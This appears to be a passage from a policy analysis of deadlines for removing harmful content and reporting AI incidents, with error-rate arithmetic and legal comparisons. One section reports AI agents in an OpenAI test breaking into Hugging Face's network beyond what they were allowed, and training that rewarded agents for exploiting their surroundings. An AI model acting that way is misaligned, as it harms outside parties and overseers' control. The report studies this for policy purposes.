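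This design makes sense only as a limit on decision time, since difficult cases take longer to decide correctly. A law based on spread would sort content by how fast its audience was growing, and the urgent cases would often be different.

In Australia, someone first complains to the national online-safety regulator, which decides whether to send the provider a notice. The provider then has 24 hours from that notice, so the total time to removal depends on the regulator's speed as well as the provider's.

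The EU's Digital Services Act requires a host that learns of illegal content to act "expeditiously" to keep its protection from liability. It does not set the 24-hour limit that Schneider and Rizoiu attributed to it.

The 24-hour figure probably comes from the EU's code of conduct on hate speech, a voluntary agreement with large platforms from May 2016. The companies promised to review most valid notices in less than 24 hours and to remove the content if necessary. They could take longer over the rest, and the promise covered only hate speech, not illegal content in general. In 2025, the EU brought a revised version of the code into the framework of the Digital Services Act, which makes it even easier to confuse the code with the Act.

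Unlike a fixed number of hours, "expeditiously" could in principle follow the speed of spread, because it can mean minutes for a live video of an attack and several days for an old post that nobody reads. But a platform can't be sure in advance how fast is fast enough, and a regulator that wants to penalise a slow platform has to argue each case. The vaguer wording also gives small companies less to plan their staffing around than a fixed deadline does.

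## Do deadlines for reporting AI incidents come early enough to limit harm?

When a company meets a deadline for reporting a harm to an authority, the report limits the damage only if someone who receives it acts in time. A platform that meets a removal deadline, by contrast, has taken down at least one copy of something harmful.

### Who must report, and by when

The EU's AI Act contains two reporting duties. Article 73 requires providers of high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants or decides on loans, to report serious incidents. These include deaths; serious harm to health, property or the environment; irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. The other duty requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report "without undue delay", and a voluntary code of practice specifies how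 many days that means. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act also apply to developers of the most powerful models.

| Rule | Report goes to | Limit | Clock starts when |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | A national authority or the EU's AI Office | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | The provider, or in some cases the organisation using the system, becomes aware of the incident |
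| EU code of practice | The AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities | 15 days; 10 for a death; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach; 2 for critical infrastructure | The company becomes aware that its model was involved |
| California's SB 53 | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days | The developer discovers the incident |
| California's SB 53, if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | A suitable authority, such as the police | 24 hours | The developer discovers the risk |
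| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | The state | 72 hours | The developer becomes aware of the incident |

The EU limits come from the European Commission's *Article 73* and the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), where GPAI means general-purpose AI. California's come from the statute's text at Counsel Stack, and New York's starting point comes from the 2025 bill. Illinois has also enacted a law on powerful models, SB 315. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares it with the California and New York laws. All three laws cover incident reporting.

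No company has yet had to report under Article 73. In July 2026, the EU postponed the rules that define high-risk systems. The amended text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) doesn't postpone Article 73 itself, but the article has nothing to apply to until those definitions take effect. In *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*, Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, therefore dates the reporting duty from 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as lifts. The reporting duty for general-purpose models has applied since August 2025.

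### Where the numbers came from

None of the official explanations links a deadline to how fast harm spreads. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) lists several aims for the reporting duty, including early warning of dangerous patterns, accountability for providers and timely corrective measures by authorities. It cites no measurement of how fast AI harms grow or how long an investigation takes.

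The EU deadlines depend on the severity of the harm, so an incident that spreads faster can have a later deadline. Under the code of practice, a company has five days to report that its model was involved in a cyberattack, even if the attack used a program whose copies double every few minutes. It has two days to report an irreversible failure at a single power station, which may not spread at all.

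Precedent better explains the deadlines in Article 73. The EU's Medical Device Regulation of 2017 had already set limits of 15 days for reporting a serious incident, 10 for a death and 2 for a serious threat to public health, and it allowed an incomplete first report. The Commission's draft guidance on Article 73 takes its examples of serious harm to health from guidance on medical devices. These limits make some sense for a faulty pacemaker, which harms patients at a fairly steady rate and may take its maker days to examine.

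The shorter limits resemble those in European cybersecurity and data-protection law. The EU's NIS2 directive covers the cybersecurity of essential services such as electricity and water. The Cyber Resilience Act covers software and connected products, and the limits Forkast gives for it apply to security flaws that attackers are already using.

| Law | Early warning | Fuller report | Final report |
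|---|---|---|---|
| NIS2 | 24 hours | 72 hours | One month after the fuller report |
| Cyber Resilience Act | 24 hours | 72 hours | 14 days after the fix |
| General Data Protection Regulation | – | 72 hours | – |

New York's 72-hour deadline matches the middle column. This is only circumstantial evidence that New York borrowed the figure, since three days is a natural choice for anyone who wants a short deadline that still allows some investigation.

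In July 2025, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) compared the bill's 15-day reporting deadline with New York's 72-hour deadline and asked whether an effective response required prompt reports. It also asked whether the attorney general, who would receive the reports, was the right authority to handle an imminent threat. The committee proposed a separate report to law enforcement within 24 hours for cases such as a company discovering that its model had helped develop a bioweapon, reasoning that these agencies could respond faster. This comes closer than any of the other records to fitting a deadline to a response, but the analysis does not estimate how much a harm would grow in 24 hours or 15 days. In a later analysis, the committee describes a version of the bill that sends ordinary reports to the Office of Emergency Services rather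 than the attorney general.

Article 73 requires a provider to report immediately after establishing that its system caused the incident or is reasonably likely to have caused it, with an outer limit of 15 days. A diligent company may report much earlier than that, but nothing in the article suggests that anyone measured how long it takes to establish this link.

### How much a harm grows before the report is due

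A harm that doubles every d hours grows by a factor of 2^(t/d) in t hours. The table starts when the company becomes aware of the incident, so it leaves out growth before detection. The last row adds the seven days that Article 73 gives an authority to take appropriate measures after it receives a report.

| Time since awareness | Doubling every 15 minutes | Doubling every day | Doubling every week |
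|---|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | 96 doublings | 1 doubling (2 times the harm) | 0.14 doublings (1.1 times) |
| 72 hours | 288 doublings | 3 doublings (8 times) | 0.43 doublings (1.3 times) |
| 5 days | 480 doublings | 5 doublings (32 times) | 0.71 doublings (1.6 times) |
| 15 days | 1,440 doublings | 15 doublings (33,000 times) | 2.1 doublings (4.4 times) |
| 22 days | 2,112 doublings | 22 doublings (4.2 million times) | 3.1 doublings (8.8 times) |

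An outbreak that doubles every 15 minutes would grow from one machine to 4.3 billion in 32 doublings, or eight hours. No real harm could keep doubling at that rate for 24 hours, which would be 96 doublings. A report that arrives after 24 hours therefore describes an outbreak that has already run out of machines to infect or that somebody has stopped.

The choice of deadline matters most for a harm that doubles about once a day. If the company takes 24 hours to report, the authority faces twice the original harm. If it takes 15 days, the authority faces about 33,000 times the original harm, unless there are no potential victims left before then. For a harm that doubles every week, a report after 15 days can still be useful, but the authority would face less than a third as much harm if the report came within 72 hours.

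Suppose a company becomes aware of a harm when it has reached a tenth of the largest size an authority would tolerate, and the authority can stop all further spread the moment it reads the report. Tenfold growth takes 3.3 doublings, so the harm stays within the limit only if its doubling time is at least the deadline divided by 3.3. That is about 7 hours for a 24-hour deadline, 22 hours for a 72-hour one and 4.5 days for a 15-day one. If the authority also uses its seven days under Article 73 after a 15-day deadline, the harm must take at least 6.6 days to double.

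Self-spreading programs move far too fast for any of these deadlines to limit the harm. An epidemic can grow slowly enough for a report to help, so bioweapons are one of the better arguments for California's 24-hour report. If nobody has released the pathogen, it isn't spreading yet, and a report could lead the police to the person who made it.

Harm from a faulty hosted model usually grows at a steady rate, so a late report is less disastrous, but the company can normally stop the harm before any report is due. In all four hosted-model cases described earlier, from the over-flattering GPT-4o to Fable 5, the company acted on its main service within nine days of the first clear warning. Under a 15-day deadline, each report could have arrived after the company had acted. A 72-hour deadline would have brought a report before the company's first measure in only one case, Grok's image editing.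 The warning on 5 January 2026 would have led to a report by 8 January, a day before X first limited the tool. The authorities would have learned little from that report, because the images were already public.

### Harms that outsiders can't see

A report is more useful when only the company knows about the harm. A thief who has copied a model's weights may keep quiet, and the evidence may exist only in the company's records. The EU code allows five days for reporting such a theft. That is too late to stop the first copy, but a report can still lead to a warning for likely targets such as hospitals. If the stolen model is four to seven months ahead of what anyone can download freely, five days use up only 2–4% of that lead, compared with 7–12% for a 15-day limit. The five-day limit is therefore reasonable for warning likely targets.

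Unfair decisions can also stay hidden, because a rejected job applicant rarely knows how the software treated others. The Commission's draft guidance lists a recruitment system that excludes people by ethnicity or gender as an example of a serious incident. An employer that discovers this should tell the provider within 24 hours. The provider then has up to 15 days to report it, unless the fault affects enough countries to trigger the two-day limit. The authority has another seven days to act, so up to 23 days can pass between discovery and action.

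Suppose 100 employers use the system and each wrongly rejects five people a day. If all of them continue until the authority acts, they wrongly reject 11,500 people. If the provider warns every employer on the day it learns of the fault, they wrongly reject about 500. The report still matters if the provider denies the fault or fears losing customers, because an authority can then order the provider to do what it won't do voluntarily.

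Harm to outsiders can also begin inside a company's tests. In July 2026, the model-sharing site Hugging Face disclosed that AI agents had broken into its systems. The agents ran on OpenAI models, one of them unreleased. OpenAI had told the models to hack within a test but not to attack another company. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that the agents got in through a malicious dataset and then moved through Hugging Face's internal network. Hugging Face later reconstructed more than 17,000 actions that the agents took over one weekend, or about six a minute.

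According to KQED, Hugging Face detected and shut down the intrusion days before OpenAI linked it to its own testing. Under the EU code, OpenAI's five days to report would have started only when it learned or reasonably suspected that its models were involved, which was after Hugging Face had contained the intrusion.

A report before the break-in might have done more to limit harm. OpenAI had noticed warning signs weeks earlier, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI's investigation also found that during one training run, agents increasingly learned to probe and exploit their surroundings when the intended tools failed, and that training had sometimes rewarded them for it. If OpenAI had shared this at the time, other companies could have checked their own test systems. The EU code asks for data on near misses, but only in reports on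 a serious incident, and not in the first of those reports.

SB 53 didn't cover the break-in, and Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, called that a mistake (Pho 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Because the law required no report, a shorter deadline wouldn't have helped. The July 2025 draft might have applied, since it counted loss of control that damages "rights in money or property" as a reportable incident. In August 2026, OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law, which it had originally opposed (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

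### Warning other companies

The best argument for reporting quickly is that other companies may have the same weakness. One company's incident may be over within hours while the same jailbreak or attack is only beginning to reach its competitors. For them, the delay that matters is the time between the first company's discovery and the warning they receive, and the harm they prevent may be greater than the harm the first incident caused.

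The reporting laws do little to pass such warnings on. In the EU, national authorities must immediately notify the Commission of every serious incident. The draft guidance describes the Commission's role in a single unfinished line, "Inform/Establish other market authorities – Alert System". An alert system like this would reach other authorities, but the line doesn't mention companies.

From 1 January 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must send the legislature an annual report on the incidents it has reviewed, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. If incidents occur evenly over the year, they will appear in the report six months later on average, which is soon enough to learn from them but too late to warn anyone. SB 53 also requires the office to restrict reports about companies' internal use of models to staff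 who need them. This protects trade secrets and security details but makes it harder to warn competitors quickly.

Direct warnings have been faster. During the ChainDrop outbreak, npm began removing packages 21 minutes after a user publicly raised the alarm. The alarm worked because it reached the company that controlled the registry. If the user had instead sent a confidential report to a government office, the office would have had to pass it on to the company.

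### The case against very early reports

One objection to early deadlines is that, in the first hours, a company often doesn't know what has happened, and the people who could write the report are the ones trying to stop the harm. If the harm doubles every 15 minutes and the only person who can stop it spends an hour on a form, the harm grows 16-fold in that time. If it doubles every week, the same hour adds 0.4%. The objection is therefore strong only for fast harms, which a report couldn't have helped limit anyway.

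Deciding whether to report also takes time. *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act* (2024) identifies the threshold for a serious incident as a problem, because companies may judge it differently. The draft guidance adds tests. For example, property damage should exceed 5% of the purchase price and leave the property unfit for its purpose. Infrastructure disruption counts only if it is irreversible. That may be impossible to know after two days, so the guidance recommends an initial report when in doubt. But the Commission also worries about receiving many reports on incidents that need no action. An office with a fixed number of staff would then take longer to find the urgent reports.

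Reporting in stages solves much of the problem of having to report before the facts are known. NIS2 requires a warning within one day and a fuller notification within three, and Article 73 accepts an incomplete first report. The EU code demands more of the first report, which must cover the harm, the victims, the chain of events, the evidence of the model's role and the company's response, as far as the company knows them. The analysis of root causes can come later, with updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of the incident's resolution. For a two-day deadline, a few lines and a telephone number would probably be more useful than a hurried account of the causes.

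Article 73 gives providers another reason to send a short early notice. They must inform the authorities before investigating in a way that alters the system and could obscure the causes of the incident. The draft guidance counts software updates and configuration changes as possible alterations, so a provider that wants to combine a quick fix with its investigation may need to notify the authority first. This takes only minutes if the authority accepts a short email at any hour. The provider can also save a copy of the faulty version and its records before making the change, which preserves the evidence without leaving the fault in place.

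### Whether authorities can act on a report

Governments can act within a day when they have a suitable power and decide to use it. Fable 5, for example, was offline by the evening after Amazon's chief executive raised its weakness with US officials. No reporting deadline was involved. The officials used export controls and acted on a warning from another company rather than from the model's developer.

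The EU's AI Office gained wider powers in July 2026. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the office alone now supervises AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model and those inside very large platforms and search engines, and that it will receive serious-incident reports. The amended Act lets the office inspect companies, demand access to their systems, order corrective action and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover.

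Much of the procedure is slow, however. If a national authority asks the AI Office to look into a system, the office has up to four months to say whether it will use its powers. A harm that doubles every week would grow more than 100,000-fold in that time. An authority that can't get information about the underlying model may have to wait another 30 days for the AI Office to supply it. These periods are for investigating suspected breaches of the law, whereas measures after an incident report are due within seven days. But meeting that deadline requires staff who can understand a model's failure in time, and often information that only its developer has.

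The preparations are also behind schedule. The AI Act required the Commission to issue guidance on Article 73 by 2 August 2025, but the draft is dated 23 September 2025. Latvijas Banka's page, which already includes the dates from the 2026 amendments, still lists it as a draft. The Commission has until August 2028 to assess whether the AI Office has enough powers and resources, and to report on national authorities' staff and funding. That deadline falls eight months after the first duties under Article 73 take effect, so the EU may begin receiving reports before it has formally checked whether the AI Office and national authorities can handle them.

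California's Office of Emergency Services runs a warning centre that has staff on duty 24 hours a day and alerts all levels of government, according to a background paper by the California Senate (2023). This makes it a sensible place to send an urgent report about a threat to life. But being open all day doesn't show that its staff can judge whether a developer has lost control of a model, which is a different task from telling other agencies about a wildfire.

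The state also needs the power to order a response once it understands the problem. SB 1047, a bill that California's governor vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely. The July 2025 amendments to SB 53 called only for developers to disclose whether they could do so. An official who receives a report can warn the police and other agencies, but stopping a hosted model still depends mainly on the company that sent the report.

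After the Hugging Face break-in, state officials used their powers mostly to find out what had happened. Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena in late August 2026, about five weeks after the company acknowledged its models' role. An investigation at that point can establish responsibility and may lead to safer testing, but it came too late to help stop the intrusion, which Hugging Face had ended in July.

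## What errors does a faster response cause?

A tight deadline or an automatic shutdown saves time mainly by shortening or skipping the decision stage, when somebody would check whether the alarm is right. A platform that can't finish checking doubtful posts can remove them, which causes more false alarms and takes down lawful posts, or leave them up, which misses more harmful ones. Truong and colleagues warn of this trade-off between speed and accuracy, although their simulation doesn't include it.

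### Why rare harms cause many false alarms

In 2018, the UK Home Office announced a tool that detected 94% of Daesh propaganda videos in tests, with 99.995% accuracy. The Home Office expected it to send about 50 of every million randomly chosen videos to a human reviewer. The tool is long out of date, but its published figures make the arithmetic easy to follow.

Suppose that ten videos in a million are propaganda and that the tool wrongly flags 0.005% of the others. It then finds about nine of the ten and wrongly flags about 50, so only 16% of its flags are correct. In general, the share of correct flags is

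sπ / [sπ + f(1 − π)],

where π is the share of all items that are harmful, s is the share of harmful items that the tool detects, and f is the share of harmless items that it wrongly flags.

| Propaganda videos per million | Correct flags | False alarms | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 50 | 2% |
| 10 | 9.4 | 50 | 16% |
| 100 | 94 | 50 | 65% |
| 1,000 | 940 | 50 | 95% |

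The same tool is therefore reliable on a channel where one video in 1,000 is propaganda and unreliable on a general platform.

If a reviewer needs five minutes for each flagged video, the 59 flags in the ten-per-million case take one person about five hours. Automatic removal would take down nine propaganda videos at once, along with 50 lawful ones. If a person reviews the videos first, the lawful ones stay up, but some of the propaganda also stays up for hours, and most links to a new Daesh item go out within two hours. Five reviewers could finish in an hour, so a platform can respond faster by adding reviewers instead of accepting more errors.

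### Error rates of current systems

Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) states that the company wrongly removed less than 0.1% of all content on Facebook and Instagram, and that about one removal in ten was wrong. Both figures describe the same errors, the first as a share of all content and the second as a share of removals. Nightingale, in *Meta touts reduction in policy enforcement 'mistakes'*, gives Meta's totals for the quarter as more than 36.5 million false positives on Facebook and 16.2 million on Instagram. Together that is about 570,000 a day.

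The trade news site Global Dating Insights reports that TikTok's systems handled 93.8% of violating content without human review in the second half of 2025, and that later checks confirmed 97.6% of these automated decisions. That leaves 24,000 unconfirmed decisions in every million. TikTok's and Meta's figures aren't strictly comparable, because each company judges its removals by its own rules. Meta also acknowledges that the people who label its samples sometimes make mistakes.

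None of these figures separates quick decisions from slow ones, so they can't show how many errors haste causes. Better tools may also reduce errors without taking more time. In one test at Meta, new language models detected fake celebrity accounts better than the company's existing automation and human reviewers did.

Since the Digital Services Act gave users a right to challenge moderation decisions, platforms have reversed 30% of the 165 million decisions that users appealed, according to the European Commission. People appeal mostly when they think they have a good case, so the error rate among all decisions is probably lower than 30%.

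Errors can also go unnoticed when few users appeal. EDRi (2024), a network of digital-rights groups, cites the music-sharing site SoundCloud, whose automated tools removed 15,766 items in 2023 under measures against terrorist content. Users appealed 100 of these removals, and SoundCloud reversed nine. The error rate was 0.06% if all the unappealed removals were correct, but 9%, or about 1,400 items, if they were wrong as often as the appealed ones.

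### Do deadlines lead platforms to remove lawful posts?

Fines give platforms a reason to remove doubtful posts. Suppose that a wrongful removal costs a platform an amount v in complaints and lost use, that the fine for leaving up an illegal post is F, and that the regulator catches a share e of such failures. If the platform thinks a post is illegal with probability q, removal is the cheaper choice when

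q > v / (v + eF).

Orrick gives the US penalty under the TAKE IT DOWN Act as $53,088 per violation. If v is $50 and the regulator catches every failure, the platform saves money by removing any post with more than a 0.1% chance of being illegal. If the regulator catches only one failure in a hundred, the threshold is still 9%.

*Preventing "Torrents of Hate" or Stifling Free Expression Online* (2024), by the think tank The Future of Free Speech, provides some evidence of what platforms do in practice. It covers 1,276,731 comments from 60 of the largest Facebook pages and YouTube channels in Germany, France and Sweden, of which 43,497 disappeared during two weeks in the summer of 2023. Legal experts judged that between 87.5% and 99.7% of the deleted comments were legal, depending on the country and platform. On average, more than 56% were ordinary opinions that attacked nobody. The last column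 below is the product of the first two.

| Country and platform | Comments that disappeared | Legal share of these | Legal comments lost per 1,000 posted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, Facebook | 0.58% | 99.7% | 6 |
| France, Facebook | 1.19% | 92.1% | 11 |
| Sweden, Facebook | 0.46% | 94.6% | 4 |
| Germany, YouTube | 11.46% | 98.9% | 113 |
| France, YouTube | 7.23% | 87.5% | 63 |
| Sweden, YouTube | 4.07% | 94.6% | 39 |

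The Future of Free Speech suggests that Germany's high legal shares could reflect its Network Enforcement Act, which allowed large fines against platforms. But the legal share also depends on how rare illegal comments are, so the last column is a fairer way to compare countries. On YouTube, Germany lost the most legal comments. On Facebook, it lost about half as many as France, whose 24-hour limit never took effect. The study therefore gives mixed evidence about deadlines.

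It also can't show who deleted a comment, which could have been the platform, the page's owner or the comment's author. A platform may also have good reasons to delete legal comments such as spam.

FRA's interviews about the EU's one-hour rule for terrorist content provide more direct evidence about haste, although they don't include a count of errors. A host must obey a removal order before it can contest the authority's judgement. Some companies remove the content at once and review it afterwards. Experts from some large hosts said their companies try to assess it first, but mostly have to remove it before the authority has explained its reasons. Another company expert used the phrase "better safe than sorry" to describe how small hosts react to the threat of fines.

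Muslims and Arabic speakers probably bear more of the risk of a mistaken removal order. About 84% of the orders sent through Europol's system by March 2025 targeted jihadist content, and officials told FRA that Arabic is hard to assess because a word's meaning can depend on context and dialect. The 84% share isn't itself evidence of error, since official lists of terrorist groups consist largely of jihadist ones.

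By early 2024, nobody had asked for a formal review of any removal order on human-rights grounds. A European Commission official said there was no evidence that the law had harmed individual rights. EDRi, however, thinks few people understand or use the safeguards. It also notes that German authorities wait 48 hours after a voluntary referral before they order removal. An independent reviewer could check the content during those two days without delaying the order.

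### Why France's Constitutional Council rejected short deadlines

The French parliament passed the Avia law in May 2020. More than 60 senators challenged it before the Constitutional Council, according to the Library of Congress (2020), and the Council struck down the law's deadlines in June (English translation of the ruling in Breyer, *French law on illegal content online ruled unconstitutional*).

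The law gave websites one hour to remove terrorist content or sexual images of children after a request from a government authority. The Council accepted the aim but objected that the authority alone decided what was illegal. An appeal didn't suspend the request, and no website could get a court decision within the hour. Anyone who failed to comply risked a year in prison and a fine of €250,000.

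Large platforms had 24 hours from a user's complaint to remove hateful or sexual content that was clearly illegal. They had to check every complaint against a long list of offences, some of which depend on context, however many complaints arrived at once. The Council called this time limit "extremely short", partly because many complaints might be unfounded. Platforms faced a fine of €250,000 from the first failure, with no clear defence if they were overwhelmed. The Council concluded that these rules could only encourage platforms to remove whatever people reported, whether or not it was legal.

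Speed was only part of the problem in both cases. The Council's reasoning does not rule out a short deadline with milder penalties and quick access to a judge. Breyer thought a court might annul the EU's planned one-hour rule for similar reasons, but the rule has applied since 2022. In November 2023, French campaigners challenged the national rules that implement it, and the case was still pending when FRA wrote its report.

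*Rushing to Judgment* (Mchangama, Alkiviadou and Mendiratta, 2021) compared such deadlines with the time courts take. In hate-speech cases that later reached the European Court of Human Rights, national authorities took an average of 778 days from the alleged offence to the end of the first trial. Mchangama and colleagues call the comparison only indicative. A criminal trial can end in prison, so it needs more safeguards than a removal, and much of the 778 days is presumably waiting time. The hours a judge spends on such a case would be a better guide to how long a careful decision takes. Mchangama and colleagues propose specialised, independent judicial bodies that could issue removal orders quickly.

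### False requests

The TAKE IT DOWN Act requires anyone requesting removal to sign the request and state that they are acting in good faith, according to the National Law Review. A platform may still struggle to determine within 48 hours who appears in an image and whether that person consented. Before the bill became law, the digital-rights group EFF warned that powerful people could use it to remove lawful speech they disliked.

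There is little evidence yet on how often platforms remove lawful images. The FTC (2026) announced a complaints website for people whose valid requests a platform ignored, or who found no way to make one. The announcement mentions no equivalent for people whose lawful images a platform removed, so the agency will mainly learn about failures to handle valid requests. Techdirt's *Hey Platforms* called on companies to publish figures on the requests they receive under the Act, including how many they reject as invalid.

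US copyright law has a much longer record of false notices. Automattic's *Transparency Report Update* (2026) describes 838 unusable notices from a single company in the second half of 2025. AI had generated them, and they concerned material that Automattic, which runs WordPress.com, didn't host. If each notice took ten minutes to check, together they took up about 140 hours of staff time, which delayed the response to real complaints.

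Some false takedown notices succeed. One made a news story about a search-marketing company disappear briefly, according to Techdirt's *Someone Filed a Bogus DMCA Notice to Kill a Story* (2026). The law does little to deter such notices. *Court Rules Against Citizen Journalists in DMCA Takedown Case* (Gedlu, 2026) reports that a federal court in Massachusetts allowed copyright holders to rely on a sincere belief that someone had infringed their rights, even if that belief was unreasonable. EFF, which represents the journalists in the case, plans to appeal.

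The volume of copyright requests leaves little room for human judgement. In the first half of 2026, Microsoft received requests in valid form against 254.7 million web addresses in its Bing search results, or about 16 a second, and accepted 99.71% of them. Most may well have been justified, but the acceptance rate would also be high if nobody checked them closely.

### The cost of removing too little

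Groups that support victims reply that slow or refused removal also violates people's rights. HateAid, a German organisation that advises victims of online abuse, tested five platforms between April 2024 and July 2025. HateAid's *Rights without reach* covers 301 posts that its lawyers considered very likely illegal, including threats, insults and incitement to hatred. Platforms removed 44% after a simple report in 2024 and 47% in 2025. Even after complaints and outside dispute settlement, they had removed only 57%.

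| Platform | Reports decided within 24 hours | Illegal posts removed after a report or complaint |
|---|---|---|
| X | 99% | 74% |
| Facebook | 80% | 78% in 2024, 44% in 2025 |
| Instagram | 63% | 52% in 2024, 40% in 2025 |
| TikTok | About 87% in 2024 (including complaints), 64% in 2025 | 33% in 2024, 46% in 2025 |
| YouTube, where it replied | 92% in 2024, 80% in 2025 | 38% in 2024, 28% in 2025 |

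HateAid reported only posts it believed were illegal, so its test can't measure over-removal. A platform that deleted everything people reported would score 100%. X was both the fastest platform and the one that removed the most, but this doesn't show that a platform can respond faster without losing accuracy. HateAid also notes that its sample isn't representative.

Complaints to Facebook succeeded less often when it decided them faster. In 2024, Facebook took more than a week to decide half of the complaints, and 37.5% succeeded. In 2025, it decided 94% within three days, but only 6% succeeded. Speed may not be the cause, because Meta had loosened its content rules in January 2025. But if Facebook were judged only on meeting a deadline for deciding complaints, its performance would have appeared to improve.

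Other evidence points to errors in both directions. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) covers disputes over content that platforms removed and content they left up. According to Euronews (2026), the centre overturned 70% of platforms' decisions in 1,400 cases where they had left up content reported as hate speech. People chose to bring these disputes, so the rate for all reports is probably lower. A platform can evidently delete many harmless posts and still leave up many hateful ones, and if it does, a shorter deadline alone won't fix either problem.

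### When a false alarm stops a whole service

A mistaken shutdown of a model or network affects everyone who relies on it, whereas a wrongly deleted post affects only its author and readers. Suppose an automatic circuit-breaker checks a hosted model once a minute and trips by mistake once in a million checks. A year has 525,600 minutes, so the breaker causes about one false shutdown every two years. If a real emergency occurs once in ten years, about five out of six shutdowns are false alarms.

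A second check one minute later can prevent most false shutdowns. If only 1% of false alarms last that long, false shutdowns fall to about one every 190 years, and 95% of shutdowns are justified. A harm that doubles every hour grows by about 1% during the extra minute, but a worm as fast as Slammer doubles seven times. The second check is also little help if the same software fault causes both alarms.

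In one documented case, the withdrawal of Fable 5 over a disputed alarm in June 2026 cut off lawful users for 19 days. For every million people who would have used it daily, that is 19 million lost days of use. Anthropic and the government disagreed about the danger, so the alarm wasn't proven false.

Automated moderation can also fail suddenly. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) discloses that a bug more than doubled the number of false positives during a "very brief period" in late 2025. Doubling the previous quarter's average rate would add about 24,000 errors an hour. Meta doesn't say how long the period lasted or how it affected users. Its Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews its decisions, will examine how the company disables accounts.

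On a network, short automatic quarantines limit the disruption from each false alarm, but the total disruption can still be significant. If a hospital group has 10,000 machines and each spends 20 minutes a day in quarantine by mistake, about 140 are offline at any moment. That may be tolerable for office computers but not for a server that controls medicine orders. The hospital group needs to identify such machines beforehand and use a different measure for them, such as blocking all but essential connections.

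A precaution can even remove protection, as may have happened when firewall operators blocked WannaCry's kill switch.

### Reversible first steps

A responder can act on weaker evidence if a mistake costs less. Let p be the probability that an alarm is correct, B the harm that a measure prevents if it is, and C the damage the measure does if it isn't. The measure is worth taking when pB is greater than (1 − p)C, so when

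p > C / (B + C).

Suppose deleting a post prevents 100 units of harm if the post is illegal and does 100 units of damage if it is lawful. Deletion is then justified only if the probability that the post is illegal is above 50%. Suppose also that hiding the post from recommendations prevents 60 units of harm if it is illegal and does 10 units of damage if it is lawful. Hiding is then justified above 14%, and is better than deletion up to 69%. A flag from the Home Office's tool, which had a 16% chance of being correct in the earlier example, would justify hiding a video until a person has looked at it, but not deleting it.

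| First step | What can still spread | Cost of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Warning label or a prompt before sharing | Posts whose readers ignore the warning | Some readers distrust a lawful post |
| Reduced visibility | Posts that people reach directly | A smaller audience, perhaps without the author's knowledge |
| Temporary hold on a post | Copies elsewhere | The post's early audience |
| Rate limit on an account or AI agent | Anything slower than the limit | Slower work |
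| Short quarantine of a machine | Spread between quarantines | Minutes offline |
| Deletion or full shutdown | Copies elsewhere | The whole post or service, sometimes permanently |

Truong and colleagues note that labels and prompts depend on users' willingness to respond to them, and that earlier modelling found that combining measures was effective. But the law still requires platforms to remove or block illegal content, so for such content the milder measures are mainly useful while the platform decides.

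Restoring a held post does not fully undo the damage. The median tweet gets half of its first-day views in 80 minutes, so a lawful post that returns after a day has lost most of its audience. The delay is longer under US copyright law, where a host that receives an objection from the author has to wait 10 to 14 business days before it restores the content. A platform could repair some of the damage by showing a restored post to followers as if it were new. Reducing a post's visibility does less damage at first, but authors can challenge it only if they know about it.

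Every hold also needs a rule for what happens if nobody reviews it in time. For an intimate image, the safer default is to keep it hidden, because each new view harms the person in it. A post criticizing a politician should return automatically, because otherwise a false complaint shortly before an election could keep it hidden until after the vote. Platforms can also refuse automatic holds to anyone with a record of sending false notices.

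Stolen model weights are the clearest case for acting on a weak alarm. Pausing a suspicious transfer for ten minutes does very little harm if the transfer is legitimate, while a completed theft cannot be undone. If the theft would do 10,000 times as much damage as the pause, the formula supports pausing when the probability of theft is as low as 0.01%, even though nearly all such alarms would be false.

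## How could a deadline be derived from measurements of spread?

Public-health experts and US cybersecurity officials have also set time limits for responding to harms that spread. Both groups have explained some of their reasons, so readers can see how much measurements of spread contributed to the limits.

### The 7-1-7 target for disease outbreaks

Under the 7-1-7 target, a country has seven days to detect an outbreak, one day to notify the responsible health authority and seven days to complete the first response. Tom Frieden, who once headed the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, proposed it in 2021 with others at the health organisation Resolve to Save Lives. More than 90 countries were using or testing it by 2024–25, according to Devpolicy Blog's *Stronger outbreak responses in the Pacific start with locally embedded knowledge*.

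*Why 7-1-7?* (7-1-7 Alliance, 2023) gives the reasons for the three numbers. Most priority diseases have an incubation period (the time from infection to symptoms) of seven days or less. In its guidelines for Africa, the World Health Organization (WHO) had already set a seven-day target from emergence to notification and told health workers to report suspected outbreaks within 24 hours. Past performance was also a factor. A review of 296 African outbreaks found a median of eight days to detection and three days to notification.

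7-1-7 Alliance's *Frequently Asked Questions* acknowledges that there was less evidence for the target's final seven-day limit. The African guidelines call for action within 48 hours of notification. The 7-1-7 target allows longer because it covers the completion of seven steps, including laboratory tests and advice to the public. The Alliance describes the whole target as "ambitious yet achievable".

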